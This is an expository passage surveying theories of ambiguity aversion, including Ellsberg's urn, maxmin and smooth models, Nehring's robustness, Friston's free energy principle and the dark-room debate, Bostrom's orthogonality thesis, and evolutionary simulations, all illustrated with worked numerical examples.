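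The shape of φ represents her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, both bets are worth 50 and she is neutral. If φ bends downwards, as the square root does, she values a mix of a good case and a bad one at less than their average. Klibanoff and colleagues think the model has an advantage because it separates how much ambiguity an agent perceives, which is part of her beliefs, from how she feels about it.

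Klibanoff and colleagues show that the maxmin rule is a limiting case with infinite ambiguity aversion. We can see this by replacing the square root with φ(x) = −e^(−kx), where a larger k means more aversion. The unknown urn is then worth as much to her as a sure 38 when k is 0.01, about 7 when k is 0.1, and about 0.7 when k is 1. As k grows, this value approaches 0, the expected utility in the worse of the two cases.

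In this model, an agent can have precise beliefs and still rationally avoid ambiguity. She gives exact weights to the two possible urns, and a Bayesian could average them into a probability of one half, but she doesn't treat that average as equivalent to a known probability of one half. However, someone who thinks the evidence about cydophines is too thin for a single probability will probably also think it too thin for exact weights on hypotheses, so the argument of Gilboa and colleagues can't support the smooth model. The model fits better when the hypotheses concern something an agent could eventually learn. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) give axioms for such a case, in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true probabilities.

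Neither rule captures everything people seem to dislike about unknown odds. Akita and Nakamura discuss an example by the economist Mark Machina. A box holds 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or purple. One bet pays 100 on red, 200 on blue, 100 on green and nothing on purple. Another pays 100 on red or blue, 200 on green and nothing on purple. People tend to prefer the second bet, where only the split between green and purple matters. If every composition is possible, both bets are worth 50 under the maxmin rule, and most other models of ambiguity can't produce the usual pattern either. Akita and Nakamura propose that an agent can narrow her set of distributions by thinking harder, but that this takes effort, so she prefers bets that require less thought.

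### Caring about chances

The philosopher Richard Bradley (not the Bradley who wrote with Steele) argues that an agent can dislike uncertainty about objective chances and still follow Bayesian theory. The outcomes she cares about may include her chance of winning as well as whether she wins.

Suppose the first half of a chance matters more to her than the second, so that she values a chance q at √q. The urn that is all red or all black gives her a chance of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its average value is 0.5. The urn known to be half red gives her a chance of ½, which she values at about 0.71. The arithmetic is the same as in the smooth model apart from the scale, but here she averages the values of the outcomes, as every Bayesian does.

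This description also removes the conflict with the sure-thing principle. When the ball is yellow, bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" both pay 10. But "black or yellow" had a known 2/3 chance of winning, while the chance for "red or yellow" depended on the number of yellow balls. If chances are part of the outcome, the two bets have different outcomes even when the ball is yellow, so the principle doesn't apply.

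The danger is that describing outcomes finely enough can make almost any choice consistent. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C could say that getting A instead of C is a different outcome from getting A instead of B. So a defender needs a reason to think chances are worth caring about, and lotteries provide one. If two patients have an equal claim to a single kidney, the one who loses a fair draw may still feel better treated than if a doctor had picked the other.

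That makes it plausible that a rational agent may value chances, but it doesn't show that each extra percentage point must add less value than the last. An agent who valued each point equally would be neutral to ambiguity. The approach also requires objective chances for the agent to be uncertain about. Draws from an urn have them, but it is hard to see what the chance would be that all cydophines are abordites.

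### Robustness without aversion

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that evidence can be too thin to support a single probability distribution, but doesn't agree that the rational response is to avoid ambiguity. He objects that the usual theories only describe agents who make Ellsberg's choices, without explaining why poor evidence would justify those choices. In his view, a rational agent should aim for *robustness*, choosing in a way that gives every reasonable distribution due weight and doesn't favour one arbitrarily.

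He illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager in which many jealous gods compete for followers:

| | The god of faith A exists | A rival god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live a secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Follow faith A | 9 | −11 | −1 |

Each faith offers a large possible gain and is at worst slightly worse than a secular life, but the chooser knows nothing that favours one faith over another, so picking a particular one would be arbitrary. Suppose he instead picks one at random from m faiths. If some god exists, his expected utility is 9/m − 11(m − 1)/m = −11 + 20/m. With more than 20 faiths this is below −10, so a secular life is better whether or not a god exists. To prefer one faith, he would have to act as if its god had a probability of at least 5%. He has equal grounds for doing so with every other faith, but more than 20 gods can't each have a probability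 of 5% if at most one of them exists. Nehring concludes that the chooser should live a secular life.

Most pairs of acts lack this symmetry. Under one rule Nehring has proposed, the agent tosses a fair coin between any two acts on which her reasonable distributions disagree. In Ellsberg's urn, some compositions favour black and others favour red, so she would toss a coin between betting on black and betting on red, even if black paid slightly less. She therefore rejects a single distribution but does not pay extra for known odds.

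Robustness has an unusual consequence: whether the agent chooses f or g can depend on what other acts are available. Suppose there are three states about which she knows nothing. Act f pays 0 in every state, and g pays 3 in the first and −2 in the others. Now add two more acts, one that pays 3 in the second state and −2 elsewhere, and one that pays 3 in the third state and −2 elsewhere. An even mixture of g and these two acts pays −1/3 in every state, which is less than f pays, so she chooses f. But suppose the only options are f, g and an act that pays 5 in the first state and −5 in the others. An even mixture of f and the new act pays 2.5 in the first state and −2.5 in the others. This is ½ less than g pays in every state, and under Nehring's axioms she chooses g.

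An agent who ranked acts by how good they are could not choose f over g from one menu and g over f from another. Nehring replies that robustness is a property of choosing an act from a particular menu, not of the act itself. If we require consistency between menus, his other requirements lead back to a form of the maxmin rule, so he calls ambiguity aversion "semi-rational". Someone who is surer of consistency than of robustness could instead keep consistency and give up robustness. Nehring also admits that ideally robust choices may be very hard to compute and have a somewhat "extraterrestrial flavour".

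### Permitted or required

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow an agent to have just one distribution. A set with one member is non-empty, closed and convex, and each act has only one expected utility under it, which is also the lowest. If that distribution corresponds to 40 red balls and 40 yellow, the four bets are worth 10/3, 10/3, 20/3 and 20/3, so the agent is indifferent between the first two and between the last two. She also satisfies the axiom called uncertainty aversion, which only requires a mixture of equally good acts to be *at least* as good as those acts. We could exclude her by requiring some mixtures to be strictly better, but that would build the conclusion into the axioms.

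Etner and colleagues find it odd that ambiguity aversion is an axiom. The usual axioms for expected utility don't include risk aversion, which is left to the agent's taste.

Suppose we reverse this axiom, so that an agent never finds a mixture of two acts better than the acts themselves when she is indifferent between them, and leave the other axioms alone. She then judges each act by its *highest* expected utility over the set. The proof starts by inverting her ranking. The inverted ranking satisfies the original axioms, so it orders acts by the lowest expected value of some utility function. Inverting it again changes the sign of that function, and the lowest value becomes the highest. If the set contains every composition, red is worth 10/3, black 20/3, "red or yellow" 10 and "black or yellow" 20/3. She therefore chooses black over red and "red or yellow" over "black or yellow", which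 makes her ambiguity seeking.

If we drop the axiom without replacing it, intermediate attitudes become possible. One rule gives a weight α to the lowest expected utility and 1 − α to the highest. If the set includes every composition of Ellsberg's urn, an agent who follows this rule is ambiguity-averse when α is above ½, neutral when it equals ½, and ambiguity-seeking when it is below. The smooth model also allows all three attitudes. For example, an agent whose φ squares its argument seeks ambiguity, valuing the urn that is all red or all black at 5,000 and the urn known to be half red at 2,500.

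It may not even be possible to tell from an agent's choices how cautious it is. Nehring notes that an agent with a larger set of distributions, who gives some weight to the best case, can often imitate a maxmin agent. An agent who considers 30 to 50 red balls and looks only at the worst case makes the same choices on this urn as one who considers 0 to 80 and gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. It would be hard to say which of them has the rational amount of caution.

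Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, explicitly distinguish what rationality requires from what it permits. A choice is *objectively* rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively* rational if nobody can convince her that it is wrong. In their model, she can convince others that f is at least as good as g if f does at least as well under every distribution in the set. Where the distributions disagree, her subjective preference follows the maxmin rule. Deriving that rule requires an extra axiom of caution, under which she takes a sure result unless an uncertain act is demonstrably at least as good. An agent who instead used a single distribution from the set would also agree with every demonstrable comparison, so the test of subjective rationality gives no reason to call her wrong.

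A defender who claims that rationality requires avoiding ambiguity, and doesn't just permit it, would have to show that this second agent makes a mistake. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler think she does when her evidence is thin and her distribution is arbitrary. Nehring goes further, holding that ambiguity requires a departure from expected utility. But neither argument supports ambiguity aversion specifically, since the first three also allow an agent to fall back on a default, and Nehring recommends robustness instead. Al-Najjar and Weinstein challenge even the claim that ambiguity aversion is permissible, arguing that an ambiguity-averse agent may honour sunk costs or refuse free information.

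## The view that anything that persists minimises surprise

Bayesians and defenders of ambiguity aversion disagree about how a rational agent should choose. The *free energy principle*, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from the more basic question of what it takes for anything to keep existing. *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) sets out its broadest form, which applies to every "thing" that we can tell apart from its surroundings, including cells, brains and planets. If the principle implied a dislike of uncertainty, rational agents would have that dislike simply because they persist.

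Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, argue that a thing that lasts will look as if it is keeping its surprisal low and forming beliefs about the world outside it. They assume that the thing exists and work out what it must then do, whereas many theories in biology are about what things must do in order to exist.

### From lasting to low surprisal

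A thing that lasts keeps returning to a limited range of states. A healthy person's temperature, for instance, drifts up and down but stays near 37°C. Friston and colleagues describe such systems with an equation in which the state x changes partly in a regular way, f(x), and partly through random fluctuations, ω:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω.

They assume that the system has a *steady state*, meaning that the probability p(x) of finding it in each state stays the same over the period of interest. The surprisal of a state is then −ln p(x), measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

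Suppose a person's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 37°C and a standard deviation of 0.5°C. A temperature of 38°C then has 2 nats more surprisal than 37°C, and 39°C has 8 nats more. Her temperature is usually near 37°C, so it usually has low surprisal under the curve that describes it. This is true almost by definition, since the curve gives high probability to the temperatures she usually has.

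The principle also describes how the system moves. Suppose her temperature tends to return to 37°C at a rate proportional to its distance from it, so that f(x) = −k(x − 37). If Γ is half the variance of the random fluctuations, the steady state is a bell curve with variance Γ/k. The slope of the surprisal at x is then k(x − 37)/Γ, which means that

f(x) = −Γ × (slope of the surprisal).

The regular part of the motion therefore always leads towards lower surprisal, while the fluctuations push her temperature away again. A system with several dimensions can also circulate among states of equal surprisal. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, compare this to stirring coffee after the cream has fully mixed in, when the liquid keeps moving but the mixture stays the same.

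Friston and colleagues next separate the thing from its surroundings by dividing the world into internal states, external states and a boundary between them, which they call a *Markov blanket*. In a cell, the boundary includes the surface and the filaments beneath it. The inside and the outside influence each other only through this boundary, so someone who knew its exact state would learn nothing more about the outside by examining the inside.

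Without that knowledge, the inside can be informative about the outside. If sugar in the water affects a bacterium's surface, and the surface affects its internal chemistry, a biologist could estimate the sugar level from the chemistry. Friston and colleagues generalise this. Each state of the boundary corresponds to a most likely internal state and to a probability distribution over external states, so we can treat the internal state as encoding that distribution. They call the distribution a belief, but it need not involve any thought.

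### Free energy

Bayes' rule gives the exact belief, but calculating it can be very hard when an observation has many possible causes. *Variational free energy* is often easier to calculate. For an observation o, possible causes s and a current belief q(s), it is

F = −ln P(o) + D[q(s) ‖ P(s | o)].

The first term is the surprisal of the observation. The second is the divergence of the current belief from the exact posterior, calculated by summing q(s) · ln[q(s)/P(s | o)] over the causes. This divergence is zero if the belief matches the posterior and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprisal.

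Suppose a woman hears her dog bark. The dog barks with probability 0.9 for a visitor and 0.2 for a squirrel, and she had thought the two equally likely. The probability of a bark was therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and its surprisal is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60 nats. By Bayes' rule, she should now be about 82% sure of a visitor. If her belief stays at 50%, its divergence from the posterior is about 0.26 nats, so her free energy is about 0.86 nats.

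She can find this out without knowing the posterior, because free energy is also the sum of two quantities that depend only on her current belief, her prior and the probability of a bark given each cause. *Complexity* is the divergence of her current belief from her prior. *Inaccuracy* is the average surprisal of the bark given each cause, weighted by her current belief.

| Belief in a visitor | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
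|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 82% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

Being certain that there is a visitor would explain the bark best, but one bark doesn't justify moving so far from her prior. Free energy is lowest at the exact posterior, where it equals the surprisal.

She cannot reduce free energy below 0.60 by changing her belief about the cause. To reduce surprisal itself, an agent has to change what it observes or the model it uses. Active inference, which builds on the principle, treats action as a way to change what the agent observes. When a man feels colder than his model predicts and puts on a coat, his next observations fit the model better.

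### Self-evidencing

Statisticians call P(o) the *evidence* for a model, so a system that keeps surprisal low also keeps the evidence for its own model high. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls this *self-evidencing*, a description that Friston and colleagues adopt but admit is "somewhat poetic". Self-evidencing is the closest idea in this debate to a universal drive for validation, if validation means evidence that supports one's model.

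An agent can't increase the evidence for a model by thinking well of it, or by making it so flexible that it could fit anything. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. A model on which the coin is fair gives this exact sequence a probability of 1/1024. A more flexible model treats every possible bias as equally likely. One of these biases, 60% heads, fits better than a fair coin and gives the sequence a probability of about 1/837. But many of the others fit badly, and the average over all of them is only 1/2310. The evidence therefore favours the fair coin. If there had been nine heads, the flexible model would have given the sequence a probability of 1/110, and the evidence would have clearly favoured it.

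The "model" here also covers much more than opinions. In the free energy literature, an animal's body is part of its model of the world, so a warm-blooded animal that shivers in the cold is self-evidencing, even if it doesn't care about being right. The principle also doesn't imply that an agent wants approval from others, unless the agent's model predicts approval.

Self-evidencing is harder to separate from choosing easy tests. Statisticians compare two models on the same data, but an agent that acts can choose its data, like the driver who times her route only on Sundays. An agent that only wanted to avoid surprisal might even look for a place where nothing happens.

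### The dark room

A dark, silent room seems ideal for minimising surprise, but few animals look for one and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark).

Friston replies that surprisal depends on a model. A dark room has little variety, but it can still be surprising to an animal that doesn't expect to be there. Suppose an animal's model gives each hour a 5% chance of being dark and divides the other 95% equally among four kinds of scene. Every hour in the room then has a surprisal of about 3.0 nats. Outside, if the four scenes are equally common, the average is about 1.4 nats. The animal has lower surprisal outside, although what it sees there varies more. For a cave animal whose model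 gives darkness a probability of 90%, an hour in the room has a surprisal of about 0.1 nats.

Friston accepts that this is close to a tautology, since dark-room agents can exist only if they can survive in dark rooms. He compares it to natural selection, where creatures are here because they are fit and we call them fit because they are here. But he thinks the free energy bound also explains how creatures avoid surprisal, which he says requires them to infer the causes of what they sense.

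Thornton objects that almost any behaviour reduces surprisal under some model. He imagines robots that film football matches, each with its own way of assigning probabilities. When a patch of pink appears in the picture, they all minimise surprisal, but they behave differently. One robot expects images made of blobs, so it isn't surprised and does nothing. Another expects textures and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. A third understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

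Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. Clark points out that this assumes a particular job for the robots and a particular period for the average. Friston also argues that each environment has one optimal inhabitant, and Clark replies that a wood contains many species. Clark's reply seems right. Creatures with very different habits can survive in the same wood, so the need to survive there doesn't determine how much uncertainty a creature will tolerate.

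In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone renewed Thornton's complaint. They compare Friston's reply to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. The linguist Noam Chomsky answered that such an explanation is either false or so loose that it could account for anything. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in the claim that we leave dark rooms because we predict that we won't stay in them. We may make no such prediction, and if we do, a prediction that we will do good deeds could explain charity just as easily.

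A theory on which agents only avoid prediction error must explain why they would leave a dark room to eat. Hunger alone doesn't seem to explain this. Sun and Firestone cite the philosopher Colin Klein, who notes that hunger in a dark room is perfectly predictable, since it gets steadily worse until one dies.

Learning makes the problem worse. Suppose the animal's 5% probability of darkness comes from 20 hours of experience, one of them dark. After another 100 hours in the room, 101 of its 120 hours have been dark. If it predicts from these frequencies, darkness now has a surprisal of about 0.2 nats and each scene outside has about 3.2, so leaving the room would increase its surprisal.

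An agent can always remove a mismatch between its prediction and the world by changing either one. To explain why a thirsty person drinks, the theory needs a prediction that she won't give up. But people go without water during a religious fast, or when they learn that the water is unsafe. Sun and Firestone argue that if we add an exception for each case, the prediction only describes what people do and no longer explains it.

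Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that predictions differ in *precision*, roughly how confidently the agent holds them. Some predictions about the body, such as that it will have enough glucose, are highly precise from birth and persist even in a famine. They are optimistic, and the agent makes them true by looking for food. Other expectations can temporarily become more precise, as when someone on a hunger strike puts a cause before her hunger. On this account, goals and beliefs aren't fundamentally different. A child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics has something like a goal, but if she finds she isn't that good and lowers her expectation, it becomes more like an ordinary belief.

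Van de Cruys and colleagues also point out that ordinary explanations can be circular, as when we explain charity by a wish to be charitable. Their account becomes testable once we specify the creature, its surroundings and its initial expectations. But those expectations then already include most of what we would normally call the creature's desires. A creature that confidently expects food will behave very differently from one that confidently expects novelty, and we can't use the principle to decide which to build.

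Seth, Millidge and colleagues give another answer in *Curious Inferences*. They describe the worry about self-prediction as being that it merely redefines what counts as surprising, and they turn to the long term. An agent that explores may meet more surprises today but predict better later, so it has a reason to leave the room. In their account, agents minimise *expected* free energy, the score that active inference uses to rank plans. It favours plans that the agent expects to change its beliefs. Researchers can test models based on this score, for example against people's eye movements.

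This explains some curiosity, but an agent that only wanted to predict its own future observations would gain little from exploring if it could stay safely in the room forever. Knowing what was outside would help only if the agent expected to leave or expected the room to change. Seth and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their score rewards learning directly. They argue that the reward follows from the mathematics of planning ahead, though they also note that the score has several versions and that experiments would be needed to choose between them.

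Sun and Firestone had anticipated an appeal to the long term. They doubt that everything people do outside dark rooms, such as reading poetry and riding rollercoasters, improves their later predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain these activities in detail. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, and don't claim that the principle is itself a testable hypothesis.

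### Describing a system and explaining what it wants

Suppose a weak spring holds a tiny bead in water, and water molecules jostle the bead. The equation for the bead's position has the same form as the one for body temperature, with the spring's resting point in place of 37°C. We can therefore describe the bead as tending towards lower surprisal, even though it has no desires.

A defender could answer that the bead has nothing inside it that could encode beliefs. Friston and colleagues note that the principle applies straightforwardly only to things with more internal states, and more active states, than sensory ones. But a more complex interior doesn't create a motive either. Both they and Millidge and colleagues point out that the mathematics is symmetrical. We could swap the labels "internal" and "external" and describe the surroundings in the same way. If a sailor's brain models the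 sea in this sense, then the sea also models the sailor, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the sea wants its model to be accurate.

Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the principle "is not a falsifiable theory about the way 'things' behave". They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which is not a set of instructions for throwing a ball. They add that its assumptions may be testable for a particular class of phenomena, and that a scientist who chooses a specific model for a specific creature does commit to a falsifiable theory.

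A claim about motives has to be more specific than the general principle. A curious person will open a box that an incurious person would leave shut. The principle is compatible with both, because each has her own characteristic states and therefore her own model. A woman who has spent every evening for twenty years betting on urns of unknown composition also persists, and an evening at home might have high surprisal for her.

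The principle doesn't require a lasting thing to be predictable. Friston and colleagues point out that their derivation applies equally to things with high and low entropy, and contrast candle flames with concierges. To describe lifelike behaviour, they add the assumption that the random fluctuations in a thing's own states are small.

They claim more than a loose "as if". Under certain conditions, the most likely path of a system's internal and active states matches that of a *Bayesian filter*, a method that engineers use to update estimates as data arrive. This substantial mathematical connection could help to explain how a brain tracks its surroundings, but software can run such a filter without wanting its estimates to be right.

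The match also depends on what "belief" means. The woman with the barking dog lowered her free energy from 0.86 to 0.60 by correcting a mistaken belief. In their main derivation, Friston and colleagues define the system's belief as the exact posterior, so there is no mistake to correct. The divergence is always zero, and free energy equals surprisal. They acknowledge that ordinary approximate inference is different because the agent reduces the divergence.

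Millidge and colleagues find a similar difficulty when the belief is only approximate. They attribute the approximation to the scientist who models the system, because the system itself can be regarded as using the exact posterior all along. This makes it hard to claim that every lasting system reduces error for itself.

They also point out that the argument takes the steady state as an axiom and doesn't show how a system reaches one. The mapping from the most likely internal state to the most likely external state isn't guaranteed to exist, though it does in certain cases, including some simple linear systems. Other steps require restrictions on how parts of the system circulate together, or approximate a distribution by a bell curve, which can work badly if the distribution has several peaks. They refer readers to more detailed criticisms by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai and by Aguilera and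 colleagues, and describe several of the assumptions as controversial even among researchers who work on the principle.

The steady state is an awkward assumption for living things, which grow, age and die. Friston and colleagues require it only over a particular timescale. They also give a version that describes whole paths through time, in which the separation between inside and outside doesn't depend on a steady state. These refinements may make the description apply more widely, but they don't show that minimising surprise is a motive.

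A rational agent may not even want to persist, although the argument starts from her persistence. She might knowingly give up her life to save someone else, and that choice could be perfectly rational if it serves her goals.

An engineer could still build an agent that calculates free energy and uses it to choose what to do. Minimising free energy could then count as a motive, in the sense that it would be part of how the agent makes decisions. But the agent would have this motive because of its design, and the engineer could have given it a different rule.

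## The view that these motives belong to evolved or limited minds

The last of the four answers traces these motives to the history and limits of particular minds, and not to rationality itself.

### The variety of possible minds

Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all the minds that could exist. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains had almost the same design. Since the minds we know are mostly human, we can easily mistake human traits for features of minds in general. Bostrom borrows an example of this mistake from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed an alien monster carrying off an attractive woman, as though a creature that evolved separately would find her attractive too.

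Bostrom thinks that an evolved intelligent alien might well care about food, injury and perhaps its reputation, but that an artificial mind needn't care about any of these for their own sake. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, points out that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't pursue it well. He defends a narrower thesis, which leaves out goals that are too complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this thesis for one of the remaining goals must believe that a highly motivated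 human society with a million years and huge resources could not design an efficient agent with that goal.

The thesis is about goals, so it applies to liking or disliking uncertainty for its own sake. But maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing that an agent could follow whatever its goals, so the thesis leaves open whether every intelligent agent would use it.

### An agent that likes open questions

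Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and seals the result in an envelope. An engineer builds an agent whose utility is the money it has at the end of the day, plus 3 if it still doesn't know how the coin landed. The agent may open the envelope. It may also name a side. If it does, it wins an amount b if it is right, loses b if it is wrong, and learns the result either way.

If the agent opens the envelope and names the correct side, it gets a utility of b. If it guesses without looking, its expected utility is 0. If it leaves the envelope shut and declines to guess, it gets 3. It therefore opens the envelope when b is more than 3 and leaves it shut when b is less. With no bet on offer, it would give up as much as 3 units of utility to stop someone from telling it the answer.

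This agent doesn't break any of Savage's axioms. It has one probability distribution and gives every option a number, so it can rank any two options and its preferences are never circular. It also obeys the sure-thing principle, because a state in which two acts have the same outcome adds the same amount to the expected utility of both. It turns down free information, but this doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which doesn't cover agents that like or dislike knowing something for its own sake.

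The engineer could also make the agent like ambiguity by adding 1 to its utility whenever it holds a bet whose odds it will never learn. If each bet on the urn with 40 black balls and 80 red or yellow balls pays 10, and the agent considers red and yellow equally likely, then red is worth 10/3 + 1 and black is worth 10/3, while "black or yellow" is worth 20/3 + 1 and "red or yellow" is worth 20/3. The agent therefore chooses red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", which is the opposite of Ellsberg's choices.

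When we invent a utility function to fit choices someone has already made, we risk making any choice look consistent. But Armstrong distinguishes a utility function that describes an agent's preferences from one that a programmer gives it. Here the engineer fixed the bonus of 3 in advance, so the agent would make a mistake by opening the envelope for a bet of 2.

A critic might instead call the preference for open questions itself irrational. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but notes that the man could still be perfectly good at working out means to his ends. To show that liking open questions is equally irrational, the critic would need a theory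 of which desires are reasonable, and under that theory it would also have to be unreasonable to avoid hearing the end of a novel.

An intelligent agent that loved ignorance in general would be harder to build, because it would avoid learning things it needed for its plans. The agent with the envelope doesn't have this problem because it wants only one question left open. This example is enough to refute the claim that every rational agent dislikes uncertainty for its own sake, but it doesn't show how common such exceptions would be.

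### When someone else sets the odds

Unknown odds often come from a person with something to gain. Suppose a woman announces her bet on the urn, and an opponent who must pay her 10 if she wins then decides how many of the 80 balls are red and how many yellow. If she bets on red, he makes all 80 yellow. A friend who wanted her to win would make them all red. Her expected winnings are:

| Bet on | Opponent fills the urn | 40 red and 40 yellow | Friend fills the urn |
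|---|---|---|---|
| black | 10/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| red | 0 | 10/3 | 20/3 |
| black or yellow | 10/3 | 20/3 | 10 |
| red or yellow | 20/3 | 20/3 | 20/3 |

Against the opponent, she should make Ellsberg's choices, and each bet is worth the same as under the maxmin rule. Yet she is maximising expected utility with ordinary probabilities. She doesn't violate Savage's axioms, because his theory assumes that an agent's choice doesn't affect the state, and here her bet determines what goes into the urn. With the friend, she should prefer red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

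Usually she won't know which kind of person she is dealing with. Let s be the probability of an opponent and t the probability of a friend, and assume that otherwise there are equal numbers of red and yellow balls. A bet on red is then worth 10/3 × (1 + t − s), so black is better whenever s is greater than t. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of an opponent and no chance of a friend, she should pay up to 1/3 to swap red for black. The same condition determines which of the two-colour bets is better.

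The order of moves matters too. If the opponent has to fill the urn before he hears her bet, she can choose between red and yellow by a secret coin toss and still have a one-in-three chance of winning, but she will always lose if he sees the coin before he fills the urn.

Someone who has met many such opponents might come to avoid unknown odds without thinking about it, and bring the habit into a laboratory where nobody can cheat. This could explain why people usually avoid betting on either colour from the unknown urn in Ellsberg's two-urn problem. Reasonable suspicion doesn't explain it, because an experimenter who filled the urn in advance could not have made both colours bad bets. But a habit should lose its appeal once a person sees that it doesn't fit the case. Savage understood the problem as well as anyone and still wanted to keep his choices, which is hard for this account to explain.

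### Selection in simulated populations

In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2025) simulated populations of competing agents to find out whether evolution would preserve ambiguous beliefs. They placed 200 agents on a grid of 400 cells, each with its own decision problem. Each problem had three, five or seven actions, random payoffs between 0 and 100, and a set of probability distributions that fitted the evidence. After every 50 rounds, the worst-performing tenth of the agents died and new agents replaced them. The more a type had earned, the more likely a new agent was to be of that type. They ran each version of the simulation 100 times, for up to 500 generations.

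Expected utility agents picked one distribution at random from the set and acted on it. Maxmin agents and *regret minimisers* used the whole set. Regret minimisers worked out the most that each action could fall short of the best one under any distribution in the set, and chose the action for which this shortfall was smallest. There were a few other types of agent, including one that acted at random.

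When agents faced problems alone, regret minimisers usually took over with three actions, and expected utility agents usually took over with five or seven. Maxmin agents did badly. In games with random payoffs, the types that used whole sets did somewhat better, but expected utility agents were still strongest overall. With seven actions, maxmin agents and regret minimisers survived in about 20% of runs.

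The result was very different in *coordination games*, where each player does best by matching the other's action, as when two people choose where to meet. Either maxmin agents or regret minimisers quickly took over every time.

The stag hunt game shows how this can happen. Hunting a hare is worth 2 whatever the other player does. Hunting a stag is worth 3 if the other player joins in and 0 otherwise. With no information about each other, maxmin agents and regret minimisers all hunt hares. An expected utility agent hunts a stag if the distribution it happened to pick gives the other player more than a 2/3 chance of hunting a stag. It will then often get nothing, since most of the population is hunting hares.

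The expected utility agents had different beliefs while the others shared the same set, which might seem unfair. They still rarely survived when Galeazzi and Rich gave them all the same distribution in each game, and they often coordinated on a worse outcome. For example, if everyone expects to meet in the bathroom, they will meet there, even though the bar is nicer.

These results support ambiguous beliefs more than ambiguity aversion. A regret minimiser would be indifferent between black and red in Ellsberg's urn, because each falls short of the other by at most 40 winning balls (black if there are 80 red balls, red if there are none). The same is true of the two-colour bets. Only the maxmin agents would make Ellsberg's choices, and they did badly on their own.

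The expected utility agents were also rather crude Bayesians. In the single-agent problems, the simulation drew the true distribution at random from the set. An agent that knew how this draw worked could average over the possible distributions, and no other rule would earn more on average.

### Luck that a whole population shares

Selection might also favour ambiguity aversion because relatives often have good or bad luck together. *Adaptive Preferences* (Sadowski and Sarver, 2024) builds on an argument that the economist Arthur Robson published in 1996. Suppose each individual has either 2 or 4 offspring, with equal probability. If their luck is independent, a large population triples each generation, so it grows by a factor of 9 over two generations. If they all have the same luck, one bad generation and one good one multiply the population by only 2 × 4 = 8.

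In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences* (2024), Sadowski and Sarver apply this to a small version of Ellsberg's urn. One ball is black and each of the other two is red or yellow, so there are two, one or no red balls, with equal probability. Everyone in a lineage faces the same urn in a given generation, but each individual draws a separate ball. If each winner has three offspring and each loser none, the lineage grows by these factors:

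| Everyone bets on | Two red | One red, one yellow | Two yellow | One generation of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| black or yellow | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| red or yellow | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The lineages that make Ellsberg's choices do best in the long run. Their behaviour follows the smooth model of ambiguity aversion, with the logarithm as φ.

However, an individual gains nothing by choosing this way. "Black or yellow" and "red or yellow" both give her two offspring on average, so if she only wanted as many offspring as possible, she would be indifferent between them. The expected size of her lineage is also the same for both bets. The average for "black or yellow" stays high because of a few extremely lucky histories, but in almost every long history the "red or yellow" lineage ends up larger. Selection could therefore produce ambiguity aversion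 even though the individual has no reason to have it.

The lineage can also hedge in a way that one person can't. If every member of a large lineage tosses a separate coin to choose between red and yellow, about half bet on each colour, and the lineage stays about the same size whatever is in the urn.

The result in this model depends on whether luck is shared, not on whether the odds are known. A drought that hits everyone is bad for a lineage even if its probability is known to be exactly 10%. If every individual had a separate urn, with its own unknown composition, red would be as good a bet as black. Sadowski and Sarver argue that shared luck and unknown odds often occur together, because people can learn the odds of individual misfortunes from many cases but have few cases of new technologies or climate change to learn from. They leave it as an empirical question whether people apply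 a rule suited to shared luck in laboratory experiments.

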